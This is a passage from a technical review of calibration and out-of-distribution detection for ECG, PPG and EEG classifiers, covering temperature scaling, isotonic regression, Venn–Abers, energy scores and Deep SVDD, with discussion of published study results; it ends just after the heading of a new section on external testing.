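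Wide bins can instead hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time, the bin's gap is zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that the bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of recordings. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of recordings, so eight times as many recordings would justify twice as many bins.

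Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of recordings. Confidence is often close to 1, so with equal widths, most recordings tend to fall in the last bin or two, leaving the others nearly empty. Developers comparing networks should use the same bins and test recordings for all of them.

### The Brier score and useful separation

The Brier score needs no bins. For a yes/no label it is

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

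where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of AF, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the recording shows AF and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum if the patient has AF and 0.9025 if not. Some researchers also add up the squared errors over all classes, which doubles the score for a yes/no label.

If the 1,000 ECGs in the table had yes/no labels, their Brier score would be 0.1455. Setting each group's confidence to its true accuracy would reduce the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.141. The remaining 0.141 comes from wrong answers that have the same confidence as right ones.

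Good calibration does not mean that confidence is useful for finding errors. For example, two networks might each classify 900 of 1,000 ECGs correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. The second gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.99, with 8 errors, and 200 answers a confidence of 0.54, with 92 errors. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but only the second lets a cardiologist find 92% of the errors by checking the 200 recordings with low confidence.

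In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) demonstrated the problem on real data, though the data were tabular rather than signals. They compared 21 classifiers, one of which ignored its input and always predicted the average class frequencies. This classifier had the best average rank on a measure similar to ECE, but it did poorly on the Brier score and the log-loss (the average of −log *p*).

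### Rare diagnoses and several labels

To assess the class-wise calibration of a network with sigmoid outputs, developers need a separate reliability diagram for each diagnosis. For first-degree AV block, for example, they sort all recordings into bins by the predicted probability of that diagnosis and compare each bin's mean probability with the share of its recordings that have that label.

Even the class-wise calibration error can be misleading for rare diagnoses. Second-degree AV block is so rare in PTB-XL that a network that always gave it a probability of zero would have a calibration error of only 0.0006. It makes more sense to check calibration on the recordings that received an appreciable probability, perhaps above 10%. But a test set with a tenth of PTB-XL would contain only one or two cases of this block, so developers could only report that they have too little data to assess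 calibration.

Averaging calibration error over labels also hides differences between them. *Evaluator-Dependent Patient-Adaptive ECG Lead-Channel Allocation* (2026) compared a system that selects ECG leads for each patient against a fixed set of leads on the five diagnostic groups of PTB-XL. With the patient-specific selection, the average class-wise ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.171. ECE fell by 0.030 to 0.043 for the four groups of abnormalities but rose by 0.028 for normal ECGs.

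### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 6, 3 and 0, for example, a temperature of 2 reduces the top probability from 95% to 79%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class does not change.

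Developers choose *T* by running the trained network, unchanged, on held-out labelled recordings and taking the value that gives the lowest log-loss. The training recordings are unsuitable because the network is right on almost all of them, so its high confidence there looks justified. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that minimising the calibration error directly can work better than minimising log-loss.

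A single temperature cannot correct every calibration error. If the ECGs in the first table had yes/no labels, the group with a confidence of 0.95 would need a temperature of 1.34, the group with 0.80 would need 1.64, and the group with 0.60 would need no change. When all three groups share one temperature, a value of about 1.39 minimizes the log-loss. It changes the confidences to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57 and reduces the ECE from 0.06 to 0.016.

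Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature, but even that can be hard to estimate from few examples. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) applied the method to three networks that classify images of cervical cells. All three were underconfident, and the correction cut their ECE by 85 to 95% with no change in accuracy. But one network's temperature ranged from 0.25 to 0.53 across five splits of the data, which the study links to its small calibration sets.

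### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it requires only that a higher score for a label, such as AF, never gets a lower corrected probability.

1. Sort the held-out recordings by their predicted probability of AF. Write 1 for each recording with AF and 0 for each without.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat this with whole blocks of averaged values until the sequence never falls.
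4. Give each new recording the value of the block that matches its score.

Suppose five recordings have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, giving corrected probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any new recording with a score above 0.7 would then get an AF probability of 100% based on two patients. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that isotonic regression can overfit small samples in this way.

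When a model predicts several diagnoses, each needs its own calibration fit and enough positive examples. *RAG-TRACE* (2026), which checks ECG reports written by AI, fitted the five diagnostic groups of PTB-XL separately. It used eight of the dataset's ten parts for training, the ninth for calibration and the tenth for testing, with no patient in more than one set. If the classes are mutually exclusive, software must also rescale the corrected probabilities to add up to 100%.

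Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can change a network's classifications. If it lowers the probability of AF from 0.55 to 0.45, the classification at a threshold of 0.5 changes from "AF" to "no AF".

### Venn–Abers calibration

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced a method to address isotonic regression's poor calibration on small samples. The method adds the new recording to the held-out set and fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the recording showed AF and once as if it did not. The two fitted values for the new recording are the ends of an interval for its AF probability.

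In the five-recording example, a new recording with a score of 0.45 falls between the two values that were in the wrong order. With a label of 0, the block becomes 1, 0, 0 and averages 0.33, and with a label of 1, it becomes 1, 1, 0 and averages 0.67, so the interval is 0.33 to 0.67. With a hundred recordings in place of each of the five, the interval would shrink to 0.498 to 0.502. A common way to combine the ends, *p*₀ and *p*₁, into one probability is *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁), which gives 0.5 in both cases.

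*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the interval always contains a calibrated prediction if the held-out recordings and the new one are exchangeable. This means they were equally likely to have come in any order, as they would be if all were drawn at random from the same patients. The interval's width depends on how many held-out recordings have similar scores, not on how familiar the new recording is, so a recording of an unknown disease will have a narrow interval if its score is common.

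The method must store the held-out scores and labels, and computing the two fits takes time. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, it more than doubled the average processor time per prediction. But it also lowered log-loss by 14% on average, the best result of the five corrections they tested, while isotonic regression slightly raised log-loss. Several of the strongest classifiers rarely benefited from any correction.

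### Why corrections fail on unfamiliar recordings

All three corrections use only the network's output and a mapping fitted to the held-out set. Two recordings with the same output therefore get the same corrected probability, even if one is clean and the other is noisy. Temperature scaling would lower the confidence on each of the 1,000 ECGs from 0.95 to 0.9275. The ECE would then be zero, but the network would still be wrong on half of the noisy recordings.

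An unfamiliar disease is a worse problem, because the held-out set contains no examples of it. If a network mistakes ventricular tachycardia for bundle branch block with 95% confidence, the correction adjusts that confidence just as it would for any other recording with the same output. Calibration also varies between hospitals, as a later section describes, so developers need held-out recordings from the setting where they will use the network.

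Corruption can also damage calibration more than the network's ability to tell classes apart. In tests on medical images, *CRS-Bench* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.63) between the two kinds of damage.

### Atrial fibrillation from pulse signals

Bench and colleagues also tested these three corrections in their November 2025 comparison of uncertainty methods on PPG. For AF, they used about 152,000 wrist PPG segments of 25 seconds. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, a large one with 50 layers and a simpler one, and corrected the probabilities with about 15,000 segments from 34 other people. The table gives the larger network's results, including separate figures for test segments with and without AF.

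| Method | ECE, all segments | ECE, no AF | ECE, AF | AF segments detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 | 64% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.139 | 69% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 | 61% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 61% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 46% |
| Venn–Abers | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 | 52% |

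Isotonic regression gave the ensemble the lowest overall error, but it worsened calibration in both classes and reduced the share of AF segments detected from 61% to 46%. Temperature scaling left the overall ECE almost unchanged but moved much of the error from AF to non-AF segments. In the diagrams, the uncorrected methods were overconfident and the corrected ones were underconfident.

Bench and colleagues argue from such results that global checks, which cover the whole test set, are not enough. A doctor often has only one or a few measurements from a patient, so the uncertainty needs to be right for that patient. Because no good measure exists for a single prediction, they recommend local checks on predictions with similar uncertainty, and checks on subgroups such as each class. They prefer the larger network's ensemble, with or without temperature scaling, based on the average of the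 two class errors.

Their general argument is convincing, but the split by true class is a questionable test of calibration because even a perfectly calibrated network can fail it. Suppose a network gives 1,000 recordings an AF probability of 0.8 and another 4,000 a probability of 0.2, and both probabilities are correct. Each group contains 800 recordings with AF. All 5,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of them are correct. But the network is right on only half of the recordings with AF and on 94% of those without, so the calibration errors by true class are 0.30 and 0.14.

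The split is still useful for showing how confidently a network misses disease. For calibration, it is better to form groups from information available at the time of prediction, such as signal quality, age or the network's answer.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. One measure in the study compares half the entropy, in bits, with the error rate, and by that measure the corrected networks were much worse than the uncorrected ones. Bench and colleagues doubt this measure because a perfectly calibrated network that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 would still have an error of 0.13. The measures based on confidence largely agreed with each other, whether they used equal-width bins, equal-count bins or a smooth curve.

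A serious limitation is that the test set's 15,377 segments come from only 19 people with AF and five without it. Small differences, such as 0.050 versus 0.055, could easily reverse with other volunteers. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), an official project document, presents the same evaluation, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Blood pressure from pulse signals

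To estimate blood pressure, Bench and colleagues used ten-second PPG segments from surgical patients, whose true pressure was measured by a sensor in an artery. In one version of the task, the same 1,293 people supplied the training, calibration and test data. In the other, the 144 test patients were new, and the calibration set came from 45 others.

The networks estimated a blood pressure and a likely range around it. To check the ranges, the researchers grouped predictions by their predicted standard deviation and compared it with the typical size of the errors in each group. The calibration errors below are the average relative difference between the two. They are for the simpler network using quantile regression, which learns the limits of a range directly. All figures are for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings.

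| | Same people in training and test | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when always predicting the training median | 14.9 mmHg | 14.9 mmHg |
| Lowest average error of any method | 8.4 mmHg | 12.3 mmHg |
| Calibration error before correction | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| Calibration error after isotonic regression | 0.016 | 0.098 |

The correction worked well when the test included the same people but did harm when it included only new people. Conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of each range using errors on the calibration set and has a statistical guarantee, also failed on new people. In one case the ranges should have contained 68% of the true systolic pressures, but the adjustment lowered the share from 66% to 61%.

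Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients were too different, but they do not rule out a fault in their implementation or draw a firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients. The first explanation is plausible because 16,200 segments from 45 people are much less informative about a new patient than the same number of segments from different people would be. Even the best networks did only slightly better on new people than a constant guess. Individual errors also varied widely among predictions with the same stated uncertainty.

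### Potassium levels from the ECG

von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction*, found a similar gap between ranking and calibration. They trained networks to estimate the concentrations of potassium, calcium, sodium and creatinine in the blood from ECGs recorded at six emergency departments around Stockholm. Only potassium worked well enough for them to study uncertainty. The potassium data comprised 290,889 ECGs from 165,508 patients, and the average error on new patients was 0.285 mmol/l.

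Von Bachmann and colleagues used five networks that each predicted a potassium level and a variance. They used the average variance to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between the five predicted levels to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A last-layer Laplace approximation gave a second epistemic estimate. When they removed the most uncertain predictions, the average error of the rest fell steadily, so ranking predictions by uncertainty was useful. However, the uncertainty values were poorly calibrated, and the researchers warn that uncalibrated uncertainty can create false trust in a model.

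The researchers also added random noise to the ECGs. At the strongest level, the average error rose by 21%, the aleatoric estimate by 23% and the ensemble's disagreement by 52%, while the Laplace estimate more than doubled. The estimates rose by very different amounts, so at most one could have stayed in proportion to the error. When the researchers instead hid random parts of the trace, the uncertainty estimates did not detect the damage. A simple check for missing signal should catch such recordings before they reach the network.

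### Confidently wrong answers

A correction can improve the ECE and still leave many wrong predictions with high confidence. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, tried to reduce these errors by calibrating suspicious predictions separately. Their method finds the 20 held-out examples whose internal features are most similar to the new input's, and uses the network's performance on them to judge whether the new prediction is likely to be right. Predictions that pass this check get ordinary isotonic calibration, while a second isotonic fit pulls the probabilities of the others towards equal values for all classes.

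The experiments used photographs. In one experiment with 20 classes, an answer counted as certain if its entropy was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Isotonic regression | Separate treatment of suspicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but certain, share of all images | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Right and certain, share of all images | 63.0% | 50.5% |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.065 |

The method removed almost two-thirds of the confident errors, but it also removed many confident correct answers and raised the ECE. Gharoun and colleagues deliberately accept the higher ECE because they want to use low confidence to decide which images to send to a person, and do not need it to be an exact probability.

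However, ordinary isotonic regression with a stricter entropy limit of 0.3 gives much of the same benefit more simply. It reduced confident errors to 3.2% of images, while 52.3% were still classified correctly and with certainty. The more complex method also marked 47% of the images as suspicious, although the network was wrong on only about 21%, so more than half of the marked images had been classified correctly.

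Looking at neighbours adds information that the output probability lacks, and the same idea could help with noisy ECGs if the held-out set includes similar noise. It would help less with an unfamiliar disease whose features resemble those of a healthy heart, because the nearest neighbours would be normal recordings that the network classified correctly, and the method would leave the network's confidence high.

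## Detecting recordings unlike the training data

A recording of a disease that the network never learned can pass the quality check and get a confident prediction, even after calibration. To catch such recordings, developers compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which should rise as a recording becomes less like the training data, and reject any recording that scores above a threshold. They usually set the threshold using only familiar recordings, for example so that 95% of them pass, because they have no examples of diseases they did not anticipate. Recordings of diseases in the training set count as familiar, so a detector attached to an AF classifier should accept recordings of AF.

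### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the highest class probability, with a low value taken as a sign of an unfamiliar recording. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a recording with logits of 6, 3 and 0 gets the same top probability (95%) as one with logits of 1, −2 and −5, although the second fits every class much worse.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on the overall level of the logits:

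*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*),

where *T* is a temperature, normally 1. The two recordings above have energies of −6.05 and −1.05, and the higher value marks the less familiar one. On photographs, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, switching from the maximum probability to energy cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51% to 33%. The AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919.

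Energy can distinguish familiar recordings from unfamiliar ones only if the familiar ones get larger logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training has this effect because it raises the logit of the correct class. However, adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the training loss, so the loss does not directly control the energy.

*ReAct* (2021) introduced a correction for unfamiliar inputs that produce a few abnormally large values in the layer before the logits. It replaces each value *h* in that layer with min(*h*, *c*), then computes the logits as usual and the energy from those logits. If three values of 0.5, 1.2 and 9 all have a weight of 1, a limit of *c* = 2 reduces their total contribution to a logit from 10.7 to 3.7. Developers can set *c* at, for example, the 90th percentile of the values for familiar data.

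### Scores from features, reconstructions and densities

The Mahalanobis distance uses the values in the layer before the logits directly. These values are called features. If *h* holds the features of a new recording, μₖ the average features of class *k*, and Σ the covariance of the training features around their class averages, the squared distance to the nearest class is

minₖ (*h* − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μₖ).

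The inverse covariance scales each difference by that feature's usual spread. A difference of 0.5 is small for a feature with a standard deviation of 2 but large for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), experiments on photographs suggest that the directions in which features vary least matter little for classification but help detect anomalies.

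The method assumes that each class forms a compact cluster, and whether this is true depends on the network. In *Open Horizons* (2025), another study of photographs, the distance did poorly with two convolutional networks but reached an AUROC of 0.88 with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Energy was more consistent across the three networks.

An autoencoder compresses a recording into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the signal from them. Developers train it on familiar recordings and use the reconstruction error to score how unfamiliar a new recording is, assuming that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar recordings badly. But a flexible autoencoder may rebuild them well, because the trace of a disease absent from the training data still consists of ordinary slopes and peaks.

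Normalising flows are generative models that estimate a recording's probability density, or likelihood, by turning the recording into random noise through reversible steps. Unfamiliar recordings should have a low likelihood, but a model may assign a high one to any signal whose neighbouring samples fit together plausibly.

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a network φ to map familiar recordings close to a fixed centre *c*. It scores a new recording *x* by its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖², without reconstructing the recording or estimating a density. Training includes no unfamiliar recordings, so the network isn't explicitly trained to map them far from the centre.

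### Technical changes in EEG recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) compares scores from a classifier with scores from a generative model, using EEGs from more than 2,300 people. The classifier labelled two-second segments as normal or abnormal. The researchers altered the test segments to imitate the effects of a wrong setting or a misplaced cable, then used AUROC to measure how well each score separated the altered segments from the originals.

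| Change | Maximum probability | Energy | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate of 200 instead of 100 per second | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| About a tenth of the channels in the wrong order | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.754 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |

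Typicality measures how far a segment's log-likelihood lies above or below the average for the training data. Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter and Gouk helped develop, uses a generative model to turn the segment into noise and checks whether the noise follows the expected bell curve.

The classifier's own scores mostly did about as well as guessing. Likelihood did far worse than guessing on heavily smoothed segments, because the model nearly always gave them a higher likelihood than the originals. Typicality corrects this error by also flagging segments with unusually high likelihood.

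Confidence was still useful for finding errors on familiar segments. On Bomatter and Gouk's original segments, rejecting answers with a calibrated confidence below 60% raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while SITN raised it only to 80.8%. They also tested an equal mix of original segments and segments with the wrong sampling rate, on which the classifier's accuracy was 67.5%. The confidence check raised this only to 69.3%. SITN raised it to 80.7% but kept only 49.5% of the segments. Using both checks raised accuracy to 84.1% and kept 43.7%.

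A hospital could catch some of these technical changes by checking the settings stored with each recording, but it has no such check for a disease that the network has not learned.

### Six filters for noise and unseen disease

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, tested whether one small filter in front of an ECG classifier could detect both unusable noise and unseen disease. They compared six kinds of detector, each limited to 512,000 parameters so that it could run on a wearable device, and tried 100 configurations of each. Three were Deep SVDD, a normalising flow and an ordinary autoencoder. The other three, like the autoencoder, are based on reconstruction. A variational autoencoder differs from an ordinary one by also controlling the distribution of the compressed numbers. Masked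 anomaly detection hides each point of the signal in turn and predicts it from the rest. A diffusion model adds noise to the recording and tries to restore the original.

Each disease test withheld one of the four abnormal diagnostic groups of PTB-XL from training. Training recordings with that label were removed, even if they also had a familiar one, while test recordings with it were kept. The noise test used the single-lead Brno recordings, split by patient. A ten-second window counted as unusable if at least one second of it had the worst quality grade. The table gives each detector's best AUROC, averaged over five runs.

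| Detector | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | Infarction | ST/T changes | Unusable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.992 |
| Masked anomaly detection | 0.811 | 0.749 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.971 |
| Normalising flow | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.650 | 0.666 | 0.975 |
| Autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.656 | 0.591 | 0.616 | 0.991 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.781 | 0.652 | 0.579 | 0.617 | 0.984 |
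| Diffusion model | 0.764 | 0.607 | 0.518 | 0.576 | 0.957 |

Deep SVDD gave an unusable window a higher anomaly score than a usable one in 99% of pairs, but it scored an unseen infarction above a familiar recording in only 69%. Even the weakest result for noise was much better than the best result for any disease. The choice of detector hardly affected the noise results but greatly affected those for conduction disturbance and infarction.

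The noise and disease tests differed in dataset, number of leads and preprocessing, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable. The noise test was also easy, because windows with clear QRS complexes but unreliable P and T waves counted as usable. Still, severe noise should be easier to detect than most unseen diseases, because a trace without reliable QRS complexes is much further from the training data.

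A single score also cannot show whether an unusual recording needs to be repeated or reviewed by a doctor, so the quality check is better kept separate, even if the filter can detect noise.

### Why infarction and ST/T changes were hard to detect

Ibrahim and colleagues attributed the poor results for infarction and ST/T changes mostly to overlap between diseases. Hypertrophy and conduction disturbances often cause secondary changes in the ST segment and T wave. When the researchers withheld the ST/T group, many recordings with these changes remained under other labels, so the detectors learned to treat the changes as typical of the training data.

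The same team later found that this could not be the whole explanation. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the disease tests and added Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, scoring each recording by how much the predictions disagreed. These are the best AUROCs for three of the methods.

| Unseen group | Deep SVDD | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
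|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 0.779 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.685 |
| Infarction | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.692 |
| ST/T changes | 0.665 | 0.740 | 0.732 |

ST/T changes were the hardest group for Deep SVDD to detect but the easiest for dropout and ensembles. Ibrahim and colleagues now call the overlap explanation plausible but say they have not established it. They suggest that predictions may disagree more when a recording contains changes that matter for diagnosis, even if the waveform looks ordinary. For instance, an ST change that fits several known diseases could easily make the networks disagree. Because of the overlap, a filter that models only the waveform may miss a disease that still makes a classifier uncertain.

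### What the accuracy gain means

In a second experiment, the 2025 study put Deep SVDD in front of a classifier and added electrode-motion noise to about 16.5% of the PTB-XL test recordings. A recording was invalid if it had the added noise or an unseen disease. Accuracy counted both correct diagnoses of valid recordings and rejections of invalid ones. The filter raised accuracy by up to 21 percentage points, with the largest gain when conduction disturbance was the unseen group. Accuracy peaked when the filter rejected 20 to 40% of recordings. Beyond that, it fell because the filter removed more recordings that the classifier could have diagnosed.

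A classifier without a filter cannot reject recordings, so every invalid one counts as an error. If 35% of recordings are invalid and the classifier labels 65% of the valid ones correctly, its overall accuracy is 42%. Even a perfect classifier could reach only 65% without a filter. A device that rejected everything would score 35% without diagnosing anyone. The 21-point gain shows that the filter removed many invalid recordings, but not that the system diagnosed 21% more patients correctly.

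In the 2026 study, the filter improved accuracy by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over a classifier that rejected nothing. Dropout and ensembles are a fairer comparison because they can also reject recordings. The filter's peak accuracy was 61.6 to 65.1% across the four disease groups, compared with 60.1 to 62.8% for dropout and 61.6 to 63.3% for ensembles. All these figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the configurations and rejection thresholds using test results.

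The filter's clearer advantage was that it used less energy than methods that run the classifier repeatedly. On a small processor made by NXP, which employs two of the researchers, the filter and classifier together used 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules per recording at peak accuracy, compared with 52.5 for thirty dropout passes and 8.8 to 17.5 for ensembles. One pass of the same classifier with no rejection would use about 1.75 millijoules, less than the filter and classifier together.

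### A filter applied to 1,000 recordings

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 recordings, of which 50 show a disease that the network has not learned. A filter catches 60% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen disease | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Familiar | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 24% of the rejected recordings show an unseen disease. The filter misses another 20 that do, and the classifier will give them a familiar label or call them normal. If 5 of the 1,000 recordings showed an unseen disease, the filter would catch 3 and wrongly reject about 100, so only 3% of its rejections would be correct.

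This hypothetical filter is probably better than the real ones. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar recordings follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.86. Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of only 0.692 for infarction. Under the same assumption, a filter with that AUROC would catch about 14 of the 50 unfamiliar recordings if it wrongly rejected 10% of familiar ones. Deep SVDD's AUROC for noise was 0.992, which would catch 49 of 50 unusable recordings at the same 10% rejection rate.

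### Energy and ReAct on single heartbeats

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, reported much better results for some unseen types of heartbeat. They used one lead from MIT-BIH and from INCART, a collection of 75 recordings, and kept each test recording out of training. Their classifier combined three convolutional layers with attention. They withheld some types of beat from training and compared energy and ReAct with the maximum probability for detecting them. The last column gives the percentage of unseen beats accepted as known when the threshold accepted 95% of the known beats.

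| Withheld beats | AUROC, maximum probability | AUROC, energy with ReAct | Unseen beats accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH: atrial premature and right bundle branch block | 0.704 | 0.973 | 5.7% |
| MIT-BIH: ventricular premature and left bundle branch block | 0.718 | 0.849 | 55% |
| INCART: atrial premature | 0.143 | 0.696 | 100% |

(The study's text defines the last measure the other way round, but the percentages fit whole numbers of unseen beats.)

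The result of 0.973 depends almost entirely on right bundle branch block, which accounts for 1,254 of the 1,331 unseen beats. The other 77 were atrial premature beats. At the chosen threshold, the detector missed 76 unseen beats. Yu and colleagues don't break these down by type, but nearly all of them may well have been atrial premature beats. The INCART test supports this, because all 290 unseen beats there were atrial premature beats and the detector missed every one. Such a beat often has an ordinary QRS complex and stands out mainly because it comes early. The stated input length was only 260 milliseconds, too short to show when the previous beat occurred.

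The second MIT-BIH test was also narrower than its design suggests. Its test recordings contained no beats with left bundle branch block, so all 2,457 unseen beats were ventricular premature beats.

It is unclear how much ReAct helped. For that second test, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.543 for energy alone, which would mean that ReAct added 0.306. But the 0.543 is probably a mistake, because they also report a detection error of 21.16%, the average of the error rates on known and unseen beats at the best threshold, and any detector with that error must have an AUROC of at least about 0.58. In the other two tests, ReAct added 0.013 and 0.053. Yu and colleagues also chose ReAct's limit *c* using test data that included the unseen beats, which would not be available for an unknown disease.

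### Learning from unlabelled ECGs with unknown classes

Unseen diseases can also cause errors during training. Hospitals have many unlabelled ECGs, and developers often have a partly trained network label them, then train it further on the labels it is confident about. If some of these ECGs show diseases outside the network's list, the network learns wrong labels for them.

*SafeECGMatch* (Koh and Jang, 2026) is designed to filter out such recordings during training. The system has two branches, one for the ECG trace and one for its frequencies, and each branch has a classifier and a detector for unknown classes. A branch trains on an unlabelled recording only if its detector rates the recording as familiar and its classifier's confidence is high. The system regularly recalibrates the classifiers and detectors using validation data.

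On PTB-XL, Koh and Jang used 150 labelled ECGs (50 each for normal hearts, infarction and conduction disturbance) and 14,850 unlabelled ones. The unknown groups, ST/T changes and hypertrophy, made up 30% or 60% of the unlabelled ECGs. The following results are for the 60% setting.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ECGs only | 73.4% | 0.236 |
| FixMatch, with no detector for unknown classes | 81.9% | 0.166 |
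| OpenMatch, with a detector but no calibration | 83.0% | 0.155 |
| CaliMatch, with a detector and calibration | 83.1% | 0.054 |
| SafeECGMatch | 84.3% | 0.047 |

Using the unlabelled recordings produced most of the gain in accuracy, even with no protection against unknown classes. Calibration during training produced most of the fall in ECE, and adding the frequency branch to CaliMatch's approach improved both measures slightly. With 30% unknown recordings, SafeECGMatch was more accurate (85.2% against 84.5%), but CaliMatch had the lower ECE (0.039 against 0.045).

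On a second collection from several hospitals, with 312 labelled and 30,826 unlabelled ECGs, SafeECGMatch reached 82.9% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.052 with 30% unknown recordings. With 60% unknown recordings, accuracy fell to 78.0% and ECE rose to 0.086.

Koh and Jang do not report how many unknown recordings their detectors caught, or give an AUROC to compare with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. They also split the recordings at random and do not mention keeping each patient's ECGs in the same split. Their results show that a network can learn safely from a mixed collection, but not that it would recognise a new disease in use.

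### Choosing which classes to hold out

The difficulty of a test for detecting unseen diseases depends on which diseases developers hold out of training. An easy mistake is to take the unseen recordings from another database, because the detector can then tell them apart by the machine or filter used instead of the disease. Familiar and unseen recordings should therefore come from the same hospitals and devices.

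The held-out diseases should also resemble the known ones. For a network trained to recognize bundle branch block, ventricular tachycardia is a more useful test than a flat line because it also widens the QRS complex. Cardiologists can list the diagnoses that are easy to confuse with the known ones and dangerous to miss. Developers can then hold out each in turn and report the results separately. Averaging the four Deep SVDD results gives 0.73, which obscures the difference between 0.798 for hypertrophy and 0.678 for ST/T changes.

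In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested seven detection scores on EEGs from 206 people and found that performance depended on which seizure types were treated as unknown. Four rare types were always unknown, and the researchers also withheld each of four common types in turn. The best score, the Mahalanobis distance, reached an average AUROC of 0.66 on the rare types. On the withheld common types, no score had an AUROC above 0.58 in new patients. Two of the common types are broad categories for seizures without more specific features, so they overlap with the others.

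A detector can also mistake a new patient for a new disease. For one seizure type withheld from training, the energy score's AUROC was 0.60 in patients new to the network but 0.51 in patients whose other seizures were in the training data. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues took all their test recordings of known types from new patients too, which makes the comparison fairer. But only 17 people had the rare types, so the scores may partly reflect those people's peculiarities.

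Developers need to remove every training recording that has the held-out label, including recordings that also have other labels, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. With a foundation model, they should also check the pretraining data, because millions of unlabelled ECGs probably include many examples of the supposedly unseen disease. If they use one unseen disease to set a threshold or the ReAct limit, they need a different unseen disease, from different patients, for the final test.

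## Testing the model on other hospitals, devices and patients

An external test keeps the diagnoses the same but changes the hospital, the device or the patients. A model's results at its own hospital are a poor predictor of how it will do in such a test. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes two models that detect a weakly pumping heart from the ECG, one trained in Boston and the other at Keio University Hospital in Japan. Both had an AUROC of 0.914 on their own hospital's patients, but on outside data the Boston model scored 0.905 and the Keio model 0.856.

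### Setting up the test

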